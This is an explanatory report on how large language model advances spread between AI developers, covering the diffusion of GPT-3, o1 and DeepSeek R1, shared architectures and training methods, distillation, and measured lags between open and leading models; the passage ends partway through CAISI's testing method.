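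Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, is the fullest attempt to work out how models like GPT-3 spread. Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022. For each of nine models, including GPT-3, he estimated when its developer finished it, how much compute it took, what that compute cost and how many people worked on it. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine models counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning they had a similar design and purpose to GPT-3, used at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute and performed about as well or better.

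| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | GPT-3 finishes training (Cottier's best guess) |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher, a better model |
| May 2021 | The South Korean company Naver announces HyperCLOVA, the first comparable model the public hears of |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B |
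| May 2022 | Meta releases OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 |

DeepMind therefore had a better model seven months after the paper, though it did not disclose it for another year. If Cottier's date for GPT-3's training is right, DeepMind was actually about 14 months behind OpenAI.

Outsiders had to wait 23 months before they could obtain a model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B. It scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which Cottier counted as equal. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, perhaps hundreds to thousands of people. Even in November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download.

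The copy was much cheaper than the original. The ranges below are 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta trained on newer Nvidia chips that could be up to six times as efficient, which explains much of the fall. Cottier thinks published findings and free software also made the job technically easier.

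Compute was the main obstacle for followers, costing about 16 times as much as staff in the average project (with an interval from 3 to 81). Expertise was the next obstacle, and Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of collective experience training models with billions of weights. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the ideas were public. He was 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, only companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million had built a similar model, sometimes with a university or state body as a partner.

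Using a finished model took far fewer resources than training one. In 2022 BigScience, an international research project, released the weights of BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. Cottier estimated that a suitable graduate with three months to prepare could run it for a day and produce 150 million words for $240 of computing.

### Why DeepMind and Google had not built it first

None of these obstacles applied to DeepMind or to Google's own AI laboratories, which were then separate from it. They had the money, the engineers and the data, and Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based. Cottier concluded that they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and the benefits of scale so predictable. In January 2020, an OpenAI paper on "scaling laws" had shown that a model's errors fell along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute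 grew. GPT-3 was an expensive demonstration that scaling up along this curve was worthwhile. After seeing it, DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. In Cottier's view, little else that OpenAI published about GPT-3 made a significant difference to either.

In 2020, someone at Google could have truthfully said that Google was already able to use every technique in the GPT-3 paper, and the paper could still have changed what Google did next. This complicates the claim that rivals already know.

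Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. For this estimate, he first asked how much later than May 2020 experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, and combined three answers.

| Basis | Months later | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| Upper end of the range around that trend | 2 | 50% |
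| A researcher who had trained large models | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. He then reduced it to six because the trend did not fully capture the top laboratories' growing interest in large language models since 2018, and because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either laboratory's plans.

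The average depends heavily on its inputs. The two-month figure, which has half the weight, is an estimate by eye from a chart of how far above the trend the largest models tended to be. Without the 25-month figure, the average drops from 11 months to about 5 before any further adjustment.

Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, gave Cottier the most direct testimony. He said DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He did not make clear whether the push came from the paper, the excitement that followed, or inside knowledge of GPT-3 before the paper appeared. The six months may therefore include some effect that OpenAI could not have prevented by staying silent.

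Cottier also estimated that, without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have discovered one or the other within about six months, again with an interval from 1 to 18 months. This reuses his earlier estimate, so it does not confirm it. Some separate evidence suggests that independent discovery was not imminent. OpenAI probably finished GPT-3 seven months before publishing it, and no other company announced anything comparable in that time or for a year afterwards. Most projects to build comparable models took well under a year, which suggests that the models that did appear were started after the GPT-3 paper.

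Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that made these models easier or likelier to build, ahead of donated computing and free software. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity by writing a dull paper and skipping its usual blog post. Internet searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for six weeks. In mid-July 2020, people with early access began posting examples of what it could do, such as writing working computer code, and searches peaked within two weeks. Cottier could not establish that the publicity, rather than the paper itself, influenced any particular laboratory.

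OpenAI and DeepMind also delayed publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, after allowing about three months to test each model and write the paper. Both companies seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays probably slowed followers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. If other laboratories started work because they saw GPT-3, the four-month delay could have postponed their start by about as long.

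### How small publications add up

Meta and EleutherAI had decided to copy GPT-3, so they needed the details far more than the insight. Many of those details came from companies other than OpenAI. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of datasets, smaller models, software and published settings speeds up the spread of a large model that its developer has kept private.

The clearest example is Megatron-LM, the software Nvidia wrote to train its enlarged version of GPT-2 across many chips. Nvidia published the code in 2019 because it wanted people to train such models on its hardware. OpenAI never released the equivalent software for GPT-3. Meta, AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience used Nvidia's code for their large models. Data spread similarly. The Brown students had to rebuild GPT-2's training text because OpenAI had not released it, and Brown University's *Four years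 later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported nearly 500,000 monthly downloads of their version. EleutherAI assembled a larger collection called the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

Cottier tried to estimate what some of these pieces were worth:

- The lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months (one to six), but Meta's OPT-175B by only about two weeks (one to six).
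- The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks (one to ten).
- OpenAI's published settings for GPT-3 spared EleutherAI an expensive search for its own. He gives the saving as two weeks in one place and a month in another. In general, he thinks such settings save 8% of the compute needed for a copy (1–20%).

The difference between Meta and EleutherAI in the first item fits the earlier argument about absorption, although most of EleutherAI's contributors worked part-time, which lengthened its delays in calendar time. Cottier was 90% confident that training code published a year or more late saved the leading developers no more than a month, since they had their own code.

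He ranks new findings about method as the most important thing to keep private. In 2022 DeepMind published its work on Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Applying this finding cut the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 by about a factor of three, and developers could get the full saving without access to Chinchilla itself.

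Cottier acknowledges that his study covers only a few models in one narrow field, that many of its estimates span a factor of ten, and that some of its conclusions are based mainly on reasoning and intuition. The study also cannot count models that nobody announced.

### o1: the method concealed

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought, working through the problem before they answer. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and each round makes it more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to right answers.

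OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with both more of this training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm or the data, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took its stated reason of "competitive advantage" to mean that it did not want other companies training on the hidden text. He also recorded that on release day the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei praised the results of a smaller version but added, "Obviously I cannot spill the secret".

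Rivals still caught up quickly. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, about ten weeks after o1, and Alibaba and Google followed with theirs by the end of the year. In January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that DeepSeek gave away the weights and described the training closely in a paper. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

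One explanation is that DeepSeek had found the method independently. Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote that month that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek had certainly been working in this direction, having published in February 2024, seven months before o1, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The algorithm, which appeared in a paper on a model for mathematics, has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer according to how much better it is than the group's average. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether it would have used the algorithm on anything like R1's scale that winter if o1 had not appeared.

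Leaders of rival laboratories played down R1's novelty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found that this kind of training greatly improved performance on tasks such as mathematics. He considered R1 essentially a replication of o1, and much less innovative than the ordinary language model DeepSeek had built it on. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised DeepSeek's work in February but said that it used known techniques and contained no new scientific advance. These remarks are poor evidence of what anyone knew in August 2024, because both men had a reason to make DeepSeek look less impressive and were commenting months after o1's release, when every laboratory knew that the approach worked.

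Two pieces of hearsay bear on that more directly. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic built its own version of a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. And according to a second-hand account posted online, OpenAI employees wrongly believed when they released o1 that the other leading companies had already worked out something similar. Both stories could be true. If they are, *A* was about two weeks for Anthropic but *D* was considerably longer, so the announcement saved Anthropic significant time even though OpenAI had explained very little. OpenAI would also have made an easy mistake in this kind of reasoning, which is to assume that rivals already know.

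Learning that something works can help a laboratory a great deal, because it can then put its best people on the problem without worrying that there is no solution. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that a second athlete broke within weeks of the first. Around the time of DeepSeek's rise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was relatively easy to copy something that you know works, International Intrigue reported. A company that sells a product cannot hide that it works, since customers have to see what it can do.

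Rivals may also have relied on clues in public research. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces a four-year line of work leading to o1 and R1. Google researchers showed in 2022 that large models solve more problems if asked to write out their steps. In 2023, OpenAI published work on rewarding a model for each correct step as well as for the final answer. But these clues suggested different methods. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps and using a search technique from game-playing programs, but reported that neither worked well for R1. Rewarding only correct final answers worked better. While OpenAI kept its results secret, each rival had to run its own experiments to find this out.

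The remaining explanation is distillation from OpenAI's models. *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (O'Brien and Chan, 2025) reported that OpenAI and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had both suggested this, but that neither had yet disclosed specific evidence. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek replied that it had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have learned from them indirectly.

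That is the company's own account, but other facts make distillation an unlikely explanation for the reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought, so there was little to copy. DeepSeek also described an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without worked examples, using only feedback on whether its answers were right. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 16% to over 70% during training. Because DeepSeek had published the method, other groups could check that it worked. Answers from OpenAI's models could still have improved the model DeepSeek started from.

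These explanations are compatible. DeepSeek probably had most of the parts by September 2024, and o1 gave it good reason to combine them on a large scale.

### AlphaFold 2

An earlier case from biology is simpler because the followers were academics and the dates are clear. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In late 2020 it won CASP, the field's regular competition, by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined the design but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

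According to Epoch AI, the RoseTTAFold team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared the sequences of related proteins, used the attention mechanism found in language models, and was trained end to end to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. They did not know its exact design, its training objective or the many refinements to its training. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold probably used about half as much training compute (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹), so more compute might have closed some of the gap.

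Capable followers used the outline and the proof of success to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2 in about seven months. The unpublished details probably accounted for much of the remaining ten-point gap. A study that recorded only the date when somebody "reproduced" AlphaFold 2 would miss the advantage DeepMind had kept.

### What a published and a concealed method can tell us

From the dates alone, secrecy appears useless for slowing rivals. DeepSeek took four months to follow o1, whose method OpenAI had concealed, while the quickest known follower of GPT-3 took seven, even though OpenAI had published that model's method.

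However, the two tasks were very different. Copying GPT-3 meant training an enormous model from scratch, which cost millions of dollars. A company that already had a good language model could turn it into a reasoning model with comparatively little further training, and DeepSeek said this stage cost about $294,000 for R1. The field had also changed. In 2020 most laboratories still doubted that larger language models were worth the money. By 2024 they had far more staff and chips, and were watching OpenAI for the next idea to pursue.

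DeepSeek matched o1 in four months without OpenAI's method, so publishing the method on the first day could have saved it at most four months. The actual saving would have been smaller, because DeepSeek would still have had to understand the method and train the model. This limit doesn't cover the time DeepSeek gained from learning that reasoning models worked, which could be more than four months or almost none. The GPT-3 paper contained both the method and the proof that it worked, and Cottier's six months covers both.

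Separating them would require a case in which a laboratory kept the achievement itself secret for a long time. The closest case here is GPT-3, which stayed inside OpenAI for seven months, and no rival is known to have matched it in that time. But such cases become known only when the laboratory eventually discloses the result or a rival announces the same one, so the longest-kept secrets are the least likely to be counted.

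Quick copying also doesn't mean that a follower learns everything the leader knows. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could learn everything the leaders had found, they would not need so many experiments. Even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

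The companies that followed o1 within four months all started from strong language models of their own, so their speed doesn't show how long a university group would have taken. Work after January 2025 can't show this either, because DeepSeek published its method and weights that month for anyone to use.

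## What rivals took from published work

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a technical report describing the techniques it used and where they came from. A company that uses a rival's published technique in its own model either lacked that technique or thought the published version was better than its own. The evidence that publication helped is strongest when the company's previous model didn't use the technique. A citation alone is weaker evidence, since researchers also cite work they didn't need.

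### DeepSeek's designs at Moonshot and Z.ai

In an ordinary language model, every weight helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation because the model uses only some of its weights for any one token. Google researchers described such language models in 2017. DeepSeek's version has many small experts, plus a shared one that processes every token.

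DeepSeek also redesigned attention, which a model uses to look back at earlier tokens. A model normally stores a long list of numbers for each token, so memory use grows with the text. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed list instead. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the mixture of experts makes training economical and MLA makes the model efficient to run.

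DeepSeek published its DeepSeek-V3 report in December 2024. Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model seven months later. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the model's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's and compares the two part by part.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
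| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Weights in use for each token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |

Moonshot ran its own experiments before changing DeepSeek-V3's design. DeepSeek-V3 has 32 times as many experts as it uses for each token, and Moonshot found that a ratio of 48 gave the same result with about 13% less training compute. It also halved the number of attention heads, which work in parallel and each relate a token to earlier text in a different way. Having twice as many heads improved the model's predictions by only about 1%, but would have required 83% more computation to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens.

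Moonshot therefore spent its experiments on improving a design that DeepSeek had already tested at full size. It probably needed much less than seven months to absorb the design. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's web page announcing the model, mentions that Moonlight, an earlier and smaller Moonshot model, also resembled DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek had used both MLA and its mixture of experts in V2, so Moonshot could have started reading about them before December 2024. Moonshot then kept the design for about a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, checked the configuration files for Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 and found that the models still handled text with a DeepSeek-style design.

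DeepSeek's next change to attention spread in the same way. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), a small, fast component scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one, and the model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that DeepSeek added DSA to an existing model through further training. DeepSeek also released code to make the details unambiguous. A rival with a suitable model could therefore try the idea without paying to train a new one from scratch.

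Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, did not use DSA. Of its 93 layers, 69 used Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of a record of every token, and 24 used MLA. K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot had replaced MLA with DSA in all 24 layers. Each of these layers now attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens at a time. At the end of a million-token text, that is about 500 times fewer than before, although the scoring component still has to check every earlier token.

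Moonshot evidently preferred DSA to what it had used three months before. It released K3.1 Pro eleven months after DeepSeek's paper on V3.2, but that delay is a poor measure of how long the company needed to adopt DSA, because it may have been busy with other changes.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, combined attention methods that Moonshot and DeepSeek had published separately. Its GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 11 that use DeepSeek's MLA and DSA, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai calls the model the first open frontier model to combine these two kinds of attention and says the combination greatly reduces computation.

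DeepSeek and Moonshot both wanted to improve the path that carries information from one layer to the next. DeepSeek widened it, using an idea another group had published in 2025, and added a mathematical constraint to keep it stable. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's version. Moonshot instead let each layer draw directly on earlier ones, which added about 4% to the cost of training. DeepSeek's paper probably saved Moonshot less time than it saved Z.ai, because Moonshot had its own alternative.

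### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual one, AdamW, works out the size of the change for each weight separately. In a public post in 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues described an alternative called Muon, which treats a whole grid of weights together and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. When Moonshot tried Muon on its Moonlight model, Muon did substantially better than AdamW with the same compute, model size and amount of data.

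It caused trouble in larger models, however. In a test on a model with 53 billion weights, the scores that determine how much attention each token receives rose above 1,000, high enough to make training unstable. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights behind a score whenever that score passes 100. A score of 400, for example, has to fall to a quarter of its value. The score comes from multiplying two sets of numbers, so QK-Clip halves the weights that produce each set. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its errors.

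Anyone could read the post on Muon, but Moonshot still had to test the optimizer, discover that it failed at a larger scale, and find a fix. Moonshot then published all this, which spared other companies much of the work.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists Muon among the main improvements over DeepSeek's previous models, cites both Jordan's post and Moonshot's work, and credits Muon with faster and more stable training. DeepSeek left out QK-Clip. DeepSeek is one of the strongest Chinese laboratories and invented many of the techniques that others copy, but it only started using Muon in its main models after an outsider had published it and a competitor had shown that it worked with a trillion weights. DeepSeek may have been testing Muon privately before then, but Moonshot's results must have made it less risky to use in a model with 1.6 trillion weights.

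American developers adopted Muon too. Arcee used it for a 400-billion-weight model described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Thinking Machines, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used it for most of Inkling, its first model, in July 2026. But Muon is not essential, since Microsoft's AI division still used AdamW for a trillion-weight model it described in June 2026.

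### GRPO and other borrowings at Microsoft

That model, MAI-Thinking-1, is the best-documented case of a company with plenty of compute learning from one with much less. Microsoft trained it on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its reinforcement learning used a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek published in February 2024 and later used for R1.

Earlier methods often trained a second model to estimate how well the first one should do on each problem. GRPO doesn't need the second model, because it compares several answers to the same problem with each other:

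advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model answers a problem 128 times, as MAI-Thinking-1 did, and gets it right 32 times. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. If all 128 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

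Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes several changes to GRPO, the algorithm from Hangzhou. Microsoft used only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model's behaviour, and Microsoft adjusted the upper limit automatically to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform or too random. It also discarded extreme updates that had disrupted training. The adjustable limit builds on a variation that the French company Mistral, among others, had published in 2025.

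Microsoft also took smaller things from DeepSeek. For the first round of training, it used the R1 paper's prompt, which instructs the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Like DeepSeek, it rewarded the model for not mixing languages.

One of these borrowings fixed a serious fault. When MAI-Thinking-1 wrote practice answers, it chose each token from a shortlist of the likeliest ones. Microsoft found that a run could collapse within a few steps if training then took account of tokens outside the shortlist. DeepSeek's V3.2 paper had described how to ignore those tokens during training, and Microsoft adopted this fix within about six months. Microsoft's engineers might well have found it themselves, but they would have needed more failed runs.

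Other citations record only a comparison. DeepSeek published a new way to spread work evenly among a model's experts. Microsoft compared it with a method Google described in 2020, found that the two performed about equally well, and used Google's. Someone counting citations would credit DeepSeek with helping Microsoft, although Microsoft gained almost nothing from this idea.

The main architectural idea Microsoft borrowed came from another American company, Nvidia. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) introduced LatentMoE, which compresses the information about each token before sending it to the experts. This reduces traffic between the many chips that hold the experts. Microsoft was using LatentMoE by June 2026, and Moonshot put a version of it in Kimi K3 in July. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an overall efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over K2, but that figure also includes gains from new kinds of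 attention, better data and a better training recipe, so it doesn't show how much LatentMoE contributed.

### Weights as starting points and teachers

A rival's weights let a company skip pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text.

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese laboratories hurried to build their own language models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many of them started from Meta's Llama or its architecture. The project Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, for example, took Meta's weights and trained them further on Chinese text. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the former head of Google China, Kai-Fu Lee, used Llama's architecture but trained its own weights, so it saved design work but still had to pay for pretraining.

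Llama saved Chinese companies time when they were building their first models, but they did not depend on it for long. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

DeepSeek gave a clear example of what published weights are worth when it released R1 in January 2025. It also trained several smaller Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Alibaba pretrained its largest Qwen model of that generation on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, pretraining a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training it on R1's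 answers takes about 8 × 10²⁰.

| Model | Score on a mathematics competition for American school students |
|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, trained on R1's answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

The largest of these Qwen models came close to R1 in mathematics with a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining would have needed. The smaller ones had less capacity to learn from R1. Epoch AI also found much smaller savings on difficult science questions than in mathematics. It thinks a teacher model might reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but it calls the evidence patchy.

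American companies now learn from Chinese models in the same way. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the model, Inkling, was trained partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines says it did the pretraining itself, on 45 trillion tokens, then used answers from Kimi K2.5 and other open models to prepare Inkling for reinforcement learning. This step took a small fraction of the compute for the later stages of training.

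Training on another company's model can save a lot of time even when it accounts for a small share of the compute, because the alternative is to collect good examples from people or have the model learn to reason by itself. Microsoft had MAI-Thinking-1 learn by itself. It refused to train on other companies' models because it wanted capabilities to be "learned, not inherited", though it conceded that imitation was faster. MAI-Thinking-1 and Inkling are about the same size and came out within two months of each other. Inkling scored 54.3% on one difficult programming test and MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8%. The two companies ran their tests separately, so a gap that small means little. But the scores suggest that a company with Microsoft's resources can manage without training on a rival's model, though a start-up might find that much harder.

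Microsoft used rivals' weights to check how well its own model predicted unseen text after pretraining, before later training could obscure the result. Most companies that sell access to a model don't let customers measure this, so Microsoft downloaded open models. It found that its model beat DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, but not DeepSeek-V4. A laboratory can use this comparison to decide whether to fix its pretraining or move on, even if it copies nothing from the models it tests.

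Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Of the new adapted models published there in September 2025, 63% were based on a Chinese model. These figures show that Chinese weights are widely used, but they are an imprecise measure because they count a student's experiment the same as a commercial product and leave out models that companies adapt privately.

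Paying customers use open models heavily too. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI was handling for developers at the end of March. They don't break this down by country, but the open models they single out as good enough for valuable work, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, are both Chinese. Since the weights come without the training recipe, a business that relies on one of these models has to wait for Z.ai or Moonshot to release a better one.

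### How the leaders benefit

Borrowing between countries often goes both ways. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then combining them through on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own answers and learns from how its teachers would have continued them. DeepSeek cites Thinking Machines for this method, along with an earlier paper from 2024. Thinking Machines says that Inkling's mixture of experts "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Like V3, Inkling has 256 experts to choose from, but it uses six for each token instead of eight and has two shared experts instead of one. It also has a different kind of attention and several unusual additions, including short convolutions that mix information from neighbouring tokens. Raschka points out that Thinking Machines published no test of how much these convolutions contributed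 to the result.

Large companies have the most compute to exploit published ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argues that the leaders can copy smaller laboratories as easily as smaller laboratories can copy them, especially when the smaller ones publish their models. It adds that some techniques, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. A company like DeepSeek that publishes such a technique could therefore help OpenAI or Google more than itself.

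It is hard to check whether this has happened, because the leading closed laboratories rarely describe how they build their best models, though Microsoft's report is an exception. If Anthropic had adopted DSA, or had invented something better two years earlier, outsiders would probably not know. The documented chains therefore mostly involve companies that publish, and they undercount what the leaders have taken from others.

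They also cannot show when a company would have found a technique on its own. Cloutier and colleagues describe other laboratories reverse-engineering the leaders' unpublished advances, so Moonshot might eventually have designed something like DSA without DeepSeek's paper. Moonshot's own work on attention suggests it was able to, although K3 included nothing like DSA.

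## How far followers trail: the measured lags

Technical reports record which methods a follower borrowed, but not how far it trailed the leaders at the time. Several organisations now estimate that lag by comparing test results. Their figures for 2026 mostly fall between two and eight months, and different testers' estimates for a single model can differ by that much.

### From scores to months

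To find a lag, take the score of a follower's model on release day, look up the first leading model that reached the same score, and subtract the dates:

lag = follower's release date − date a leading model first reached that score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this rule to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a mixture of hard benchmarks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had been the first closed model at that level, on 5 March. The dates are 103 days apart, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

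The lag measures how long a follower took to match an earlier model, not how far it trails the current leader. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but by mid-June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2. If a leader releases a much stronger model, that gap will grow at once, while the 3.4-month lag will stay the same. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an American closed model within 93 days on one index but trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points on another.

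A follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models, so the measured lag depends on which one you count from. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag was five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months counting from GPT-5, which it had overtaken.

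Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones from any country, while the US government's testers compare Chinese models with American ones. The choice made little difference in the spring of 2026, because the best open models were Chinese and China's closed models were no better. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, scored 149.1 on the ECI three weeks before the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The choice mattered more in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model. Open models then had almost no lag, but Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored lower than both.

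### The estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It drew one line through the best scores of all models over time and another through the best scores of open models, then measured the horizontal distance between them. Individual lags varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about one.

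Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found a lag of four months. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag was six months. The choice of rule therefore matters more than the apparent rise from three months to four, which is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error. On average, the best open model trailed the leader by 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

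The official American figures for the lag are higher. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes:

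chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

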